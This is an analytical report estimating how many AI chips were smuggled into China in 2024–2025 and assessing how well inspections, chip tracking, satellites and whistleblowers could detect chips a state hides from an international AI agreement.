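In a paper for CNAS, Grunewald and Fist estimate that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI gives their model's 90% interval as about 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, later made another estimate by taking their 2024 figure and projecting sales for 2025. Epoch AI dates his estimate to April 2025, possibly by mistake, since the CNAS paper came out that June.

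The H100e figures below are all from Epoch AI's comparison, and brackets show the published ranges.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e | Share of world stock, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 (10,000 to several hundred thousand) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 0.5% |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 0.8% |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 1.5% |
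| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) | 2.4% |
| ChinaTalk, including CNAS for 2024 | 2024–2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.01 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 2.2% |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.09 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) | 3.3% |

For the two years combined, Epoch AI's estimate is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's in number of chips but 47% higher in H100e. Much of the disagreement is about which models the smugglers moved. For 2024, CNAS assumes that 67% of the chips were H100s or H200s and the rest mostly A100s, which count as about 0.3 H100e each, for an average of 0.77 H100e per chip. Epoch AI puts the share of H100s and H200s at 83%. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips were Blackwells, at 2.5 H100e each, while ChinaTalk assumes more H100s.

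The evidence for 2025 favours the higher share of Blackwells. The Financial Times found that the B200 was the most sought-after model and widely available, the Supermicro indictment describes B200 shipments from April 2025, and most of Megaspeed's missing processors appear to be Blackwells. Because Blackwells are more powerful than earlier chips, the number of smuggled chips can level off while their total computing power keeps growing.

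The estimates also differ in how much weight they give to large cloud companies. Grunewald and Fist saw only a 20% chance that such companies were diverting chips on a large scale alongside the dealers in 2024. For that case, they modeled one to ten companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them. Three companies that each bought 32,000 and diverted 70% would add 67,000 chips, nearly half of the CNAS median. Megaspeed roughly fits this description, with 136,000 chips imported over more than two years and 37% of them missing, although the allegations became public only after the model was built.

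The three estimates fall within one another's ranges. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because ChinaTalk starts from the CNAS result and Epoch AI's dealer calculation uses the CNAS ranges. If the assumption about sales per dealer is wrong, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction. Only the list of known cases does not depend on that assumption. Grunewald and Fist warn that their method focuses on how smuggling could succeed and probably understates the difficulties.

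The same two researchers had made a much lower forecast in October 2023, when they gave a 50% chance that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024 if they made a concerted effort. Their later median for that year is eleven times that number, and even the bottom of Epoch AI's interval is five times that number. The forecast was not strictly wrong, since it gave even odds of a higher total, but it offered little warning of six-figure totals. The United States tightened its rules in the same month as the forecast, which made smuggling much more profitable.

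For an agreement that tracks new chips, the share of each year's sales that smugglers divert may be more useful than the share of the total stock. Companies sold about 10 million H100e in 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for that year implies that nearly 5% of them (range 2% to 13%) ended up in China illegally.

### Nvidia's denials and the later charges

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026). US prosecutors have charged seventeen people in six smuggling investigations under the current administration, according to the Department of Justice. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine more people, including a senior manager at Nvidia, in a case involving 130 servers with B300 chips. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees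 charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) calls this the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee for illegal exports. At eight chips per server, that is about 1,040 chips or 2,600 H100e, just over 0.01% of the world stock.

Huang changed his position on 1 December 2026, acknowledging in closed testimony to members of the House of Representatives that some Nvidia chips have reached China, according to a statement by the Democrat Gregory Meeks quoted in The Korea Times' *US lawmaker says Nvidia chief acknowledged some chips 'diverted' to China* (2026). He did not implicate Megaspeed, saying in his opening remarks that the company "did not divert chips to China to the best of my knowledge", as quoted in The Irish Times' *Jensen Huang admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026). He also denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to anyone it believed was diverting them. His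 admission confirms that smuggling happens but does little to narrow the estimates of how many chips have been smuggled.

Nvidia also argues that smuggling isn't worthwhile, because it refuses to service diverted systems and large ones are hard to run without support. The lack of support may limit what buyers can do with the chips, but it doesn't show how many they have. Nvidia also says that Chinese buyers don't need to smuggle now that Huawei's chips have improved. Some buyers paid twice the manufacturer's price for Nvidia hardware in 2024, so they evidently did not consider Huawei's chips an adequate substitute then, though Huawei's newer chips may have changed that.

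US officials appear to have raised their estimate. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, citing Bloomberg's sources, reports that they now believe China has obtained at least 115,000 restricted Nvidia processors. That would be 0.6% of the world stock if all were H100s. The figure is the planned capacity of a group of data centres in western China. Because the officials treat it as a minimum, it is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000 chips.

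The largest new US case since that estimate is against Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian computer company. Prosecutors charged him in the autumn of 2026 with smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers in 2023 and 2024, but he has not been convicted. *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes one order of 27 servers with H100s for $7.6 million, about $35,000 per chip. At that price, $300 million would buy about 8,500 H100s, or 0.04% of the world stock.

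If the charges are true, Lui's shipments would increase the total for the ten smaller cases by 30%. They shouldn't simply be added to the 660,000, because the model already allows for undiscovered smuggling. But they show that a case can take two years or more to surface, so the list of known cases for 2025 is probably still incomplete. This makes a detection rate as high as 80% harder to believe, at least for smaller schemes.

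No comparable estimate covers 2026, and smugglers' incentives have changed because the United States now allows sales of the H200 to China and investigators have broken up several large smuggling operations. The world stock has also grown, perhaps to 40 million H100e by the end of September. The smuggled share would have stayed near 3% only if smugglers had moved another 660,000 H100e in those nine months, more than Epoch AI thinks they moved in all of 2025.

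## How many chips could a state keep out of an agreement?

Smugglers moved an estimated 3% of the world's AI chips into China in two years, despite US government efforts to stop them. A state that could hide the same share from an agreement would have had about 660,000 H100e hidden at the end of 2025. The two published forecasts are mostly lower. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100e would escape monitoring, which is 0.05% to 2.5% of the world stock at the end of 2025. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that writes detailed scenarios about AI, estimates that China could secretly obtain 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power before a deal began.

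Both forecasts rely largely on judgement, because nobody has tried to hide chips from a treaty. Chip smuggling is the closest comparison, but a treaty would change who hides chips, why they hide them and who looks for them.

### Why losses could be smaller

Companies would have much less commercial reason to hide chips under an agreement than they have to smuggle them under export controls. Export controls forbid the sale, so a Chinese company that wants to own a restricted chip needs a smuggler, even if it only wants to run a chatbot. MIRI's draft agreement would let owners keep their chips and run today's models on them, provided inspectors can monitor the use. The MIRI post predicts that a strong legal market for chips would continue on these terms. Most companies would then gain more from declaring a chip than from hiding it, and the remaining buyers of hidden chips would mainly be those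 planning something forbidden.

Under an agreement, enforcement would also be broader than it is now. To comply, China's government would have to shut down the dealers who now sell restricted chips openly, and inspectors would have access to chipmakers' sales records. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the AI Futures Project's plan, argues that most chips are in data centres too large to hide and that customer records from Nvidia and TSMC would lead to the rest. Those records work well for tracing chips that the original buyer kept, but less well for chips resold two or three times through shell companies.

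Finally, the smuggled chips are spread over many commercial owners, so no single project holds all 660,000 H100e. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives says that in mid-2024 journalists interviewed members of eight separate smuggling networks, each with evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. CNAS (2025) describes an order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 each. At that price, each network had moved at least 2,000 chips, and all eight together at least 16,000 H100e (0.08% of the world stock at the end of 2025). Many shipments are far smaller. C4ADS identified 50 that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million in total. The average is $268,000, about the price of one server with eight H100s.

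To use these chips in a secret project, Beijing would have to buy or seize them from hundreds of owners, many of whom are using them. If it collected a quarter of them, it would have about 165,000 H100e, or 0.8% of the stock. Any owner or technician who lost hardware this way could also become an informant.

All of this assumes that governments badly want the agreement to work. The MIRI author acknowledges this assumption and says that leaders who believed superintelligence would probably kill everyone would accept intrusive inspections and spend billions of dollars improving them. When the AI Futures Project announced its plan, one commenter argued that under those conditions a state might not want to cheat at all. Another replied that each side could still gain power by building a slightly stronger AI than the agreement allows, however dangerous both thought AI was. The reply seems right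 as a basis for planning, since inspections are needed only if some state might cheat.

### Why a state could hide more than smugglers

Reporters were able to count the dealers in smuggled chips because smugglers have to advertise to find customers. A government doesn't need to advertise, and it runs the customs service, the police and often the electricity grid, which would normally notice an unexplained building full of servers.

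A state could also prepare during negotiations, which would take months at least, and it would know roughly which chips the agreement would cover. Chinese firms have reacted to this kind of warning before. Huawei stockpiled chip dies (the pieces of silicon that hold the circuits) and about a year's supply of high-bandwidth memory before US controls took effect, according to *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. If an agreement listed only finished chips, a list that was accurate at signing would be wrong a few months later, once the stockpiled parts had been made into more chips.

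A state gains more from preparation time when the industry is growing fast. Half of the 20 million H100e that existed at the end of 2025 had been sold during that year. If an agreement had been signed then, a state that had begun diverting chips a year earlier could have drawn on half of the world's stock as it left the factories, without having to remove any chips from existing data centres.

Domestic production matters most for China. Adding the smuggling estimate to Epoch AI's figures for legal purchases and Huawei's output gives a rough picture of the country's chips at the end of 2025, leaving out smaller Chinese makers:

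| Origin of China's chips | H100e | Share of world stock, end of 2025 | Share of China's stock | Who holds the sales records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, bought legally | 400,000 | 2.0% | 23% | Nvidia, with Chinese buyers named |
| Nvidia, smuggled | 660,000 | 3.3% | 37% | Nvidia and server makers, with foreign buyers named |
| Huawei | 710,000 | 3.5% | 40% | Huawei |
| Total | 1.77 million | 8.8% | 100% | |

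Foreign sales records directly identify a Chinese owner for less than a quarter of this computing power. For the smuggled chips, they identify a company in Singapore or Malaysia. For Huawei's chips, inspectors would depend on Huawei, which the Chinese government can instruct, and on factories in China. The factories are in China because US controls bar Chinese firms from using foreign ones, as CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* explains.

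Huawei's chips are also good enough to be worth hiding. The Council on Foreign Relations cites researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek who found that the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip at the time, performs 60% as well as an H100. How many chips Huawei can make is disputed. SemiAnalysis forecast in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Huawei could make millions in one year, but that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory would limit production the next. At Epoch AI's average of about 0.66 H100e per chip, every million Huawei chips adds 660,000 H100e, or 3.3% of the end-of-2025 stock. If the government hid 100,000 of those chips, it would have 66,000 H100e (0.3% of the stock) that no foreign company had ever recorded.

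Outsiders' estimates of China's total are too rough to reveal a loss of that size. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* finds the possible range so wide that it urges the US government to require cloud companies to identify their customers. A 20% error in the US government's own estimate would be about 350,000 H100e, or 1.8% of the world stock, which is more than the top of the AI Futures Project's range.

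The United States would have a different advantage, which is its larger stock. Its seven largest chip owners hold 15.7 million H100e, so hiding 280,000 H100e (1.4% of the world stock) would take less than 2% of their chips. China would have to hide about 16% of its chips to reach the same number. An inspector who knows a country's true total would notice a missing 16% much more easily than a missing 2%.

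### The two forecasts

The MIRI post predicts that inspectors would find the great majority of existing chips and, after monitoring begins, practically every new one. It says of the number they would miss, "Nobody knows; my guess is between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents". It gives no calculation or confidence level for this range. The range covers chips hidden before the agreement by anyone in a participating country, and ordinary gaming processors that somebody might buy in bulk and modify for AI, although the post predicts that inspectors would easily detect such purchases.

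The AI Futures Project's estimate belongs to *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down and delay superintelligence to 2040. The group released it on 9 July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A supplement on covert projects models a diversion effort by the Chinese government and puts an 80% interval of 0.1% to 1.4% on the share of the world's AI computing power it could obtain. Four assumptions go into that range:

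- China begins one year before the deal does.
- China runs the effort competently.
- The United States competently carries out the policies that the plan recommends.
- The effort counts as a success if the United States gets no unambiguous evidence of a violation.

The last condition is easier to meet than it may appear. Despite a criminal investigation, nobody has proved where Megaspeed's missing chips (0.55% of the world stock) went. By the AI Futures Project's criterion, a state whose chips disappeared like this would have succeeded in hiding them, even if many people in Washington were convinced that it was cheating. The range is therefore an estimate of how many chips a state could deny having, and some of those chips would be under suspicion from the first day.

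The plan's headline numbers don't quite match. In an online discussion, a reader quoted the supplement's median as 1.5 million H100e, and one of the plan's authors replied that this was before any allowance for later detection. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100e, against a world stock of about 200 million at the start of 2029. The quoted median is 0.75% of that stock, and the covert project's share is 0.25%. Astral Codex Ten says that the plan's authors expect to track down 98.5% of existing chips. That leaves 1.5%, or 3 million H100e, which is just above the top of the interval and twice the quoted median. The essay later says "at least 98.5%", so 1.5% is probably a cautious upper figure rather than the expected loss.

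The same essay concludes that at least 98.5% of China's chips would be at monitored sites. This does not follow, because the percentages in the supplement are shares of the world's computing power, and China has less than a tenth of it. On the end-of-2025 figures, 1.5% of the world stock is 300,000 H100e. If all of that were in China, inspectors would miss 17% of the country's computing power.

In a summary of a podcast about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox write that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that owners could declare. This may be true of chips that are running, but it can't be true of the whole stock, because about a fifth of the chips sold by the end of 2025 were still in transit, in storage or waiting for power. A state that wanted to hide chips would probably start with the ones not yet running.

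### Why the forecasts differ by so much, and so little

The forecasts differ mostly because they refer to different stocks of chips. MIRI published its draft agreement in late 2025, when the world had about 20 million H100e, and the post's forecast probably refers to a stock of roughly that size. The AI Futures Project was considering a world with ten times as many.

| Forecast | On 20 million H100e (end of 2025) | On 200 million H100e (start of 2029, in the scenario) |
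|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute, guess | 10,000–500,000 (0.05–2.5%) | 10,000–500,000 (0.005–0.25%) |
| AI Futures Project, 80% interval | 20,000–280,000 (0.1–1.4%) | 200,000–2.8 million (0.1–1.4%) |
| AI Futures Project, quoted median | 150,000 (0.75%) | 1.5 million (0.75%) |

For the 2025 stock, the AI Futures Project's interval lies entirely inside the MIRI range, but for the 2029 stock its quoted median is three times MIRI's maximum. Whether the two groups disagree therefore depends on whether the number of hidden chips grows with the industry, which the MIRI post doesn't discuss. It probably would, because a state that can divert one shipment in a hundred gets ten times as much computing power when the shipments hold ten times as much. The 200 million figure for the 2029 stock is an assumption. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI measured in 2026,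 the stock would be nearer 300 million by then, and 1.5 million H100e would be 0.5% of it.

MIRI's number covers hidden chips in every participating country, which should make it larger than an estimate for China alone. But it includes only the chips still hidden after inspections, which should make it smaller than an estimate of what China has before inspections start, such as the AI Futures Project's median.

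Smuggling offers a check on both. The low end of Epoch AI's 90% interval for smuggled chips, 1.4% of the world stock, equals the high end of the AI Futures Project's interval. Annual sales are a more useful comparison. If the world stock doubled to 200 million H100e in the year before the deal, about 100 million would be sold that year, and a diversion of 1.5 million would be 1.5% of sales. Smugglers diverted nearly 5% of sales in 2025. The AI Futures Project in effect assumes that a government with a year to prepare would divert about a third of the share that private smugglers did.

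That range is defensible if the United States enforces its controls far better than it has so far, and if a chip that must stay hidden from inspectors is much harder to obtain than one that only has to cross a border. Without much better enforcement, the range looks too low. At the 2025 rate, a year's diversion would be about 5 million H100e, or 2.5% of the 2029 stock, not counting any chips from Chinese factories. Members of the AI Futures Project have said that their intuitions about covert projects differed while they were writing and that they remain very uncertain.

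### Existing chips and new ones

Because hidden chips fail over time, a steady leak of new ones can soon matter more than the initial stock. A simple model shows the effect. Suppose a state starts with 280,000 hidden H100e, a fifth of its hidden chips fail each year, and world sales stay at the 2025 level of 10 million H100e a year:

hidden next year = 0.8 × hidden this year + newly diverted

If no new chips leak, the state has about 92,000 H100e left after five years, or 0.5% of the end-of-2025 stock. If 0.1% of new chips leak, it has about 125,000 (0.6%). If leakage continues at the 2025 smuggling rate of 480,000 a year, it has 1.7 million (8.5%), six times what it started with. Halving the state's initial stock would reduce the 1.7 million by less than 3%.

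The failure rate is a guess. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute knows of no good estimate of how quickly chips burn out, and a state could keep some chips switched off as spares. But the conclusion about leakage doesn't depend much on the failure rate.

The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes two approaches to verification through hardware, either controlling where it goes or changing how it is designed. Factory counts belong to the first approach. The MIRI post proposes that inspectors install cameras and make spot checks, counting components at several stages of production to see whether the numbers agree. Most AI chips come from versions of one TSMC manufacturing process that probably only two or three plants can run, so a small team could cover most of the world's output. Leakage at this stage would probably be very small.

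Scrap is the difficult part, because factories always produce some defective chips and the share varies from month to month. A manager could report working chips as defective and smuggle them out. Suppose a Chinese plant starts enough silicon for a million chips and 65% of them work, but it reports 60%. The difference is 50,000 chips, or about 33,000 H100e (0.16% of the end-of-2025 stock), and a 60% success rate would not look suspicious. Inspectors can prevent this only by watching the rejects being destroyed, which the MIRI post also calls for. None of these measures help at a plant that the verifying body doesn't know about.

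### What location checks can add

Once a chip has left the factory, inspectors need to know that it reached its destination and stayed there. Scher and Thiergart compare two ways to check this. Physical inspections could begin at once but require access to the data centres. The other method is to have the chip report its location remotely, in a way that its owner can't fake.

The usual proposal relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip appear farther away, but can't make it appear closer. A server in Kuala Lumpur could therefore confirm that a chip sold to a Malaysian company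 was not in mainland China, which is about 2,000 kilometres away.

This would have let investigators see within days which of Megaspeed's chips had stopped responding, rather than compare import records with a catalogue months later. It would also discourage smuggling in general, because a dealer's supplier abroad would have to explain every chip that stopped responding.

A location check is much less useful against a state that hides chips on its own territory. A chip could move from a declared data centre in Shanghai to an undeclared one 300 kilometres away and still pass a 1,000-kilometre test. More servers and faster replies would narrow the area, but not to a single building. A state could also disconnect the chip. Inspectors would then know that a particular chip was missing, which is better than not knowing it existed, but they would still have to find it. The check also covers only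 chips with the necessary key and software. Huawei's chips would need their own system, and nobody can enrol a chip that its owner never connects. On the end-of-2025 figures, Huawei's chips and smuggled chips make up 77% of China's computing power.

US rules on chip location were still mostly proposals in 2026. The Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, would require restricted chips to carry some form of location verification before export, and its supporters were still urging Congress to pass it a year later. In the meantime, officials have relied on licences and occasional visits. For one such visit, brokers in the Supermicro case filled a warehouse with dummy servers. IFP recommends that Congress and the Commerce Department close the gaps in the chip controls, and that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor other countries' AI computing power without their cooperation.

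Equipment for monitoring declared sites is also unfinished, and getting it ready will take an estimated one to two years, according to Astral Codex Ten. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle, since Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. If a deal began before the equipment was ready, human inspectors would have to track a year or two of new chip production without it. At the 2025 level of sales, every 1% of production they missed would add 100,000 H100e a year to the hidden stock, or 0.5% of the world's chips at the end of 2025.

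## Could inspectors and satellites find the missing chips?

Inspectors could find out with fairly little work whether chips are missing from declared sites, because they would only need to check a small random sample. Undeclared chips are much harder to find because inspectors don't know which buildings to visit. Satellites can help find large sites. For smaller ones, inspectors would depend mostly on informants and purchase records.

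### Sampling the declared chips

Suppose that a share *m* of the chips in a declaration are absent. Inspectors pick *n* chips from the list at random and ask to see each one. Each check has a chance of 1 − m of finding the chip in place, so the chance that every check does is (1 − m)^n. The chance of catching at least one gap is therefore

1 − (1 − m)^n

| Missing share | H100e, if the list covers the world stock at the end of 2025 | 100 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
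|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200,000 | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 10% | 26% | 95% |

If a share m of the listed chips is missing, inspectors need about 3 ÷ m random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. The number hardly depends on the length of the list, so 300 checks work about as well for 20 million chips as for 200,000. Inspectors need very few checks when a large share is missing. In the Megaspeed case, where 37% of the imported chips were missing, ten random checks would have given them a 99% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

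The formula works only if inspectors sample at random from the whole list, not just from a few convenient sites. Suppose the declared chips are divided equally among 100 sites, and every chip at one of those sites is gone. A random sample of 300 chips from the whole list would include at least one missing chip 95% of the time. If inspectors instead split the 300 checks evenly among ten randomly chosen sites, they would have only a 10% chance of visiting the empty site. They also have to notice when a chip is missing. If dummy servers like those in the Supermicro case fooled them half the time, they would need 600 checks instead of 300.

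Inspectors need a separate sample for each country. China had an estimated 8.8% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, so a worldwide sample of 300 chips, weighted by H100e, would include about 26 from China. If 1% of China's stock were missing (18,000 H100e, or 0.09% of the world stock), checking those 26 chips would have only a 23% chance of detecting the shortfall.

Chips break and clerks make mistakes, so a missing chip isn't proof of cheating. If 0.5% of chips were missing for innocent reasons, 300 random checks would find at least one missing chip 78% of the time. To enforce a tolerance of 1%, inspectors therefore have to estimate the share of chips that are missing, which takes a larger sample. With 10,000 checks, they would expect to find about 50 missing chips if 0.5% were missing and about 100 if 1% were, and chance would typically change those counts by only 7 to 10.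 With 300 checks, they would expect one or two missing chips in the first case and three in the second, and could not tell the two cases apart. Baker and colleagues warn that it may generally be hard to distinguish small violations from statistical noise using methods based on random sampling.

None of these checks would reveal an undeclared chip, because inspectors draw the sample from the declaration. If China had declared 1.5 million of its roughly 1.77 million H100e at the end of 2025 and kept every declared chip in place, it would have passed any number of checks while hiding the other 270,000 H100e (1.4% of the world stock).

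Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors verify the location and owner of random chips at every stage from manufacture to destruction. If inspectors drew the serial numbers from Nvidia's production records, undeclared Nvidia chips would also show up as missing. If the undeclared stock were as large as the one smuggled into China, 3.3% of the world total, 90 checks would have a 95% chance of turning up at least one missing chip. Baker and colleagues expect this method to be harder to apply to existing chips, though inspectors could perhaps trace many of them retroactively.

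### How visible a site is at each size

When records can no longer trace the missing chips, investigators have to look for buildings that might house them. From outside, a data centre's most distinctive features are its cooling equipment and its electricity use, and a site with fewer chips needs less of both. Koopmanschap and Barten assess four sizes of site, first assuming that nobody is deliberately hiding them.

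| Site, H100e | Share of world stock, end of 2025 | Approximate power | Typical cooling | Detectable if not hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 100 megawatts (MW) | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Yes |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Much harder |
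| 100 | 0.0005% | 0.1 MW | Ordinary commercial air conditioning | No distinctive outward sign |

Cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW. The chips for a 10 MW site fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A large array of towers beside a small building is therefore a useful clue, but far from conclusive. Three percent of a million small buildings is still 30,000, although many of those will have smaller rooftop units that an analyst could rule out.

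Inspectors could also look for data centres in electricity records, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night while most commercial buildings do not. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, which is probably an undercount. An inspectorate could visit that many, but it would also have to rule out smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 such mines, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 MW raises the count to between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres, and a 0.1 MW site uses no more power than many of the millions of mid-size commercial customers in the United States.

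Deliberate concealment makes sites harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searchers could not rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e (0.05% to 0.5% of the world stock). They think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide, but stress that the whole range is very uncertain. The top of the AI Futures Project's range, 280,000 H100e (1.4% of the end-of-2025 world stock), would fill 28 sites of 10,000 H100e, or three of just under 100,000.

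### How good is the evidence for 10 MW?

The 10 MW figure rests mainly on a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that tries to recognise data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every site above 10 MW in the available sample and missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). One of the sites it missed was a university cluster.

Four sites are too few to show where detection starts to fail, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't state how many larger ones the program examined. If it examined 20 and detected them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, by the same formula as for chip checks. They also don't give a false alarm rate, which could determine whether a nationwide search is practical. A program that wrongly flagged 1% of buildings would produce 10,000 false leads for every million it examined. Koopmanschap and Barten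 recommend using satellites as a first filter and confirming the results with other methods.

They acknowledge that the figure depends on this single analysis. They think the analysis shows that detection is possible at 10,000 H100e but doesn't establish the smallest detectable site. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have better tools than open researchers.

Some evidence suggests that the figure is too optimistic. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, written by a trained imagery analyst, concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW because smaller ones may lack clear visual features. It concludes that finding even these large sites from scratch may not be feasible, since the buildings can look too generic, and it calls automated detection "primarily conceptual at present". This may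 be consistent with Clymer's result, because judging a picture of a building already picked out is much easier than searching a country for it.

One of the federation's examples is a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. At 1,000 H100e per megawatt, it would have room for 100,000 H100e, or 0.5% of the world stock at the end of 2025. In May 2024, five months before the developer announced the project, a satellite image showed two fenced construction yards and some storage units, which could have been for almost any building. Images were much more informative once the location was public, and indicated that the steel frame was still unfinished when the developer described it as complete in April 2025.

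Satellite images give only a rough idea of how many chips a known site holds. Estimates based on the cooling equipment at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis put its power at 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW. At 1,000 H100e per megawatt, that range spans 300,000 H100e, or 1.5% of the end-of-2025 world stock. An inspector who relied on satellites alone could therefore miss a violation at a known site.

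Epoch AI has found searching open sources for data centres difficult even in the United States. Its first survey of large sites covered about 15% of the world's chips. Quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, it warns that some data centres will be too obscure for it to find and that sites under 100 MW "could add up to significant levels of AI compute". Most American owners aren't trying to fool inspectors, yet Epoch AI is still concerned about sites up to ten times as large as the 10 MW threshold.

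If satellites keep missing all sites below 10 MW, such sites will be able to hold more computing power each year, because newer chips do more work per watt. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a data centre in Nebraska had about 199,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) on 237 MW in September 2026, and Epoch AI projects 904,000 on 395 MW for the third quarter of 2028. These figures equal 1.0% and 4.5% of the world stock at the end of 2025. Computing power per megawatt would rise from 840 H100e to about 2,300. A 10 MW site with the same mix of chips would then hold about 23,000 H100e instead of 8,400, and a site with only the newest chips would hold still more.

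### Tracking chips or searching for buildings

These searches are weak, which supports Scher and Thiergart's recommendation to concentrate on tracking chips while also monitoring data centres. They also say that chips are more closely tied to AI work, which is what an agreement regulates. A large shipment of AI chips has few uses besides AI work, whereas a large building may hold ordinary web servers.

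Tracking works best for new chips. If a chip vanished before the agreement began, its record ends with its last known buyer, and investigators would still have to find the building that houses it. They could at least use chip records to work out how much to look for. If a country's records showed a gap of 50,000 H100e (0.25% of the end-of-2025 stock), they would be looking for up to five sites of 10,000 H100e, or many smaller ones.

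### Combining several weak methods

*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, a survey from 2024, describes the usual answer to the weakness of any one method. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) compares a set of methods to slices of Swiss cheese, where the solid part of one slice covers the holes in another. If the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of them works is

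1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₖ)

where each *p* is the chance that one method works. Suppose satellites have a 50% chance of finding a hidden site, intelligence agencies 40%, and whistleblowers 30%. The chance that all three fail is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 21%, so the chance of detection is 79%.

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and inspections of suspect sites only as supplements to verification, because a determined state could get around them. They describe six "largely independent" main layers. One uses security features built into the chips. Two use devices attached to the chips to record network traffic or measurements such as power draw. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

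Only some of these six layers would help find an existing hidden stock. Nobody can attach a device to a chip that inspectors have never seen, and chips already sold may lack the necessary security features. The search would therefore depend on the three layers that rely on people, plus whatever satellites and sales records contribute. A violator will also look for the weakest part of the regime. If inspectors had a 99% chance of catching misuse at declared sites but only a 40% chance of finding undeclared ones, a careful violator would use undeclared sites and face a 40% chance of being caught.

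The methods are also less independent than the formula requires. Whistleblower programmes and interviews depend on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are, so a small, closely watched team would weaken both. A hostile host government could refuse access to its airspace, electricity records and workers at once. A small site is hard to spot both from above and in electricity records.

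Suppose half of all hidden projects are careless and half are careful. Each detection method has a 70% chance of finding a careless project but only a 10% chance of finding a careful one, for an average of 40%. The methods share a common cause of failure because a careful project is hard for all of them to find.

| Number of methods | Chance of detection if independent | Chance with the common cause |
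|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 62% |
| 6 | 95% | 73% |

Going from three detection methods to six cuts the chance of missing a project from 22% to 5% in the case where the methods fail independently. In the case where they don't, the chance falls only from 38% to 27%, because the extra methods mostly catch careless projects that inspectors would have found anyway.

Correlation can also help inspectors. Baker and colleagues point out that trying to defeat one detection method often involves more people, any of whom may talk. Similarly, Koopmanschap and Barten note that a building that looks ordinary from above may still use an unusual amount of electricity. But nobody has measured how these methods perform together against a state, so the percentages in both examples are only illustrations.

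The chance of detection also depends on how long a covert run takes. If all methods together had a 5% chance of finding a site each month, they would have a 46% chance of finding it within a year but only a 19% chance within four months.

### How likely is someone to talk?

People are the most promising source of information about sites that satellites can't identify. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these lists probably omit many who built or maintained the data centres. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%, but it would fall to 25% if each had a 0.1% chance. For a team of 50, the chances would be 39% and 5%. Baker and colleagues add that AI may take over more of the engineering, which would leave fewer people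 to report violations.

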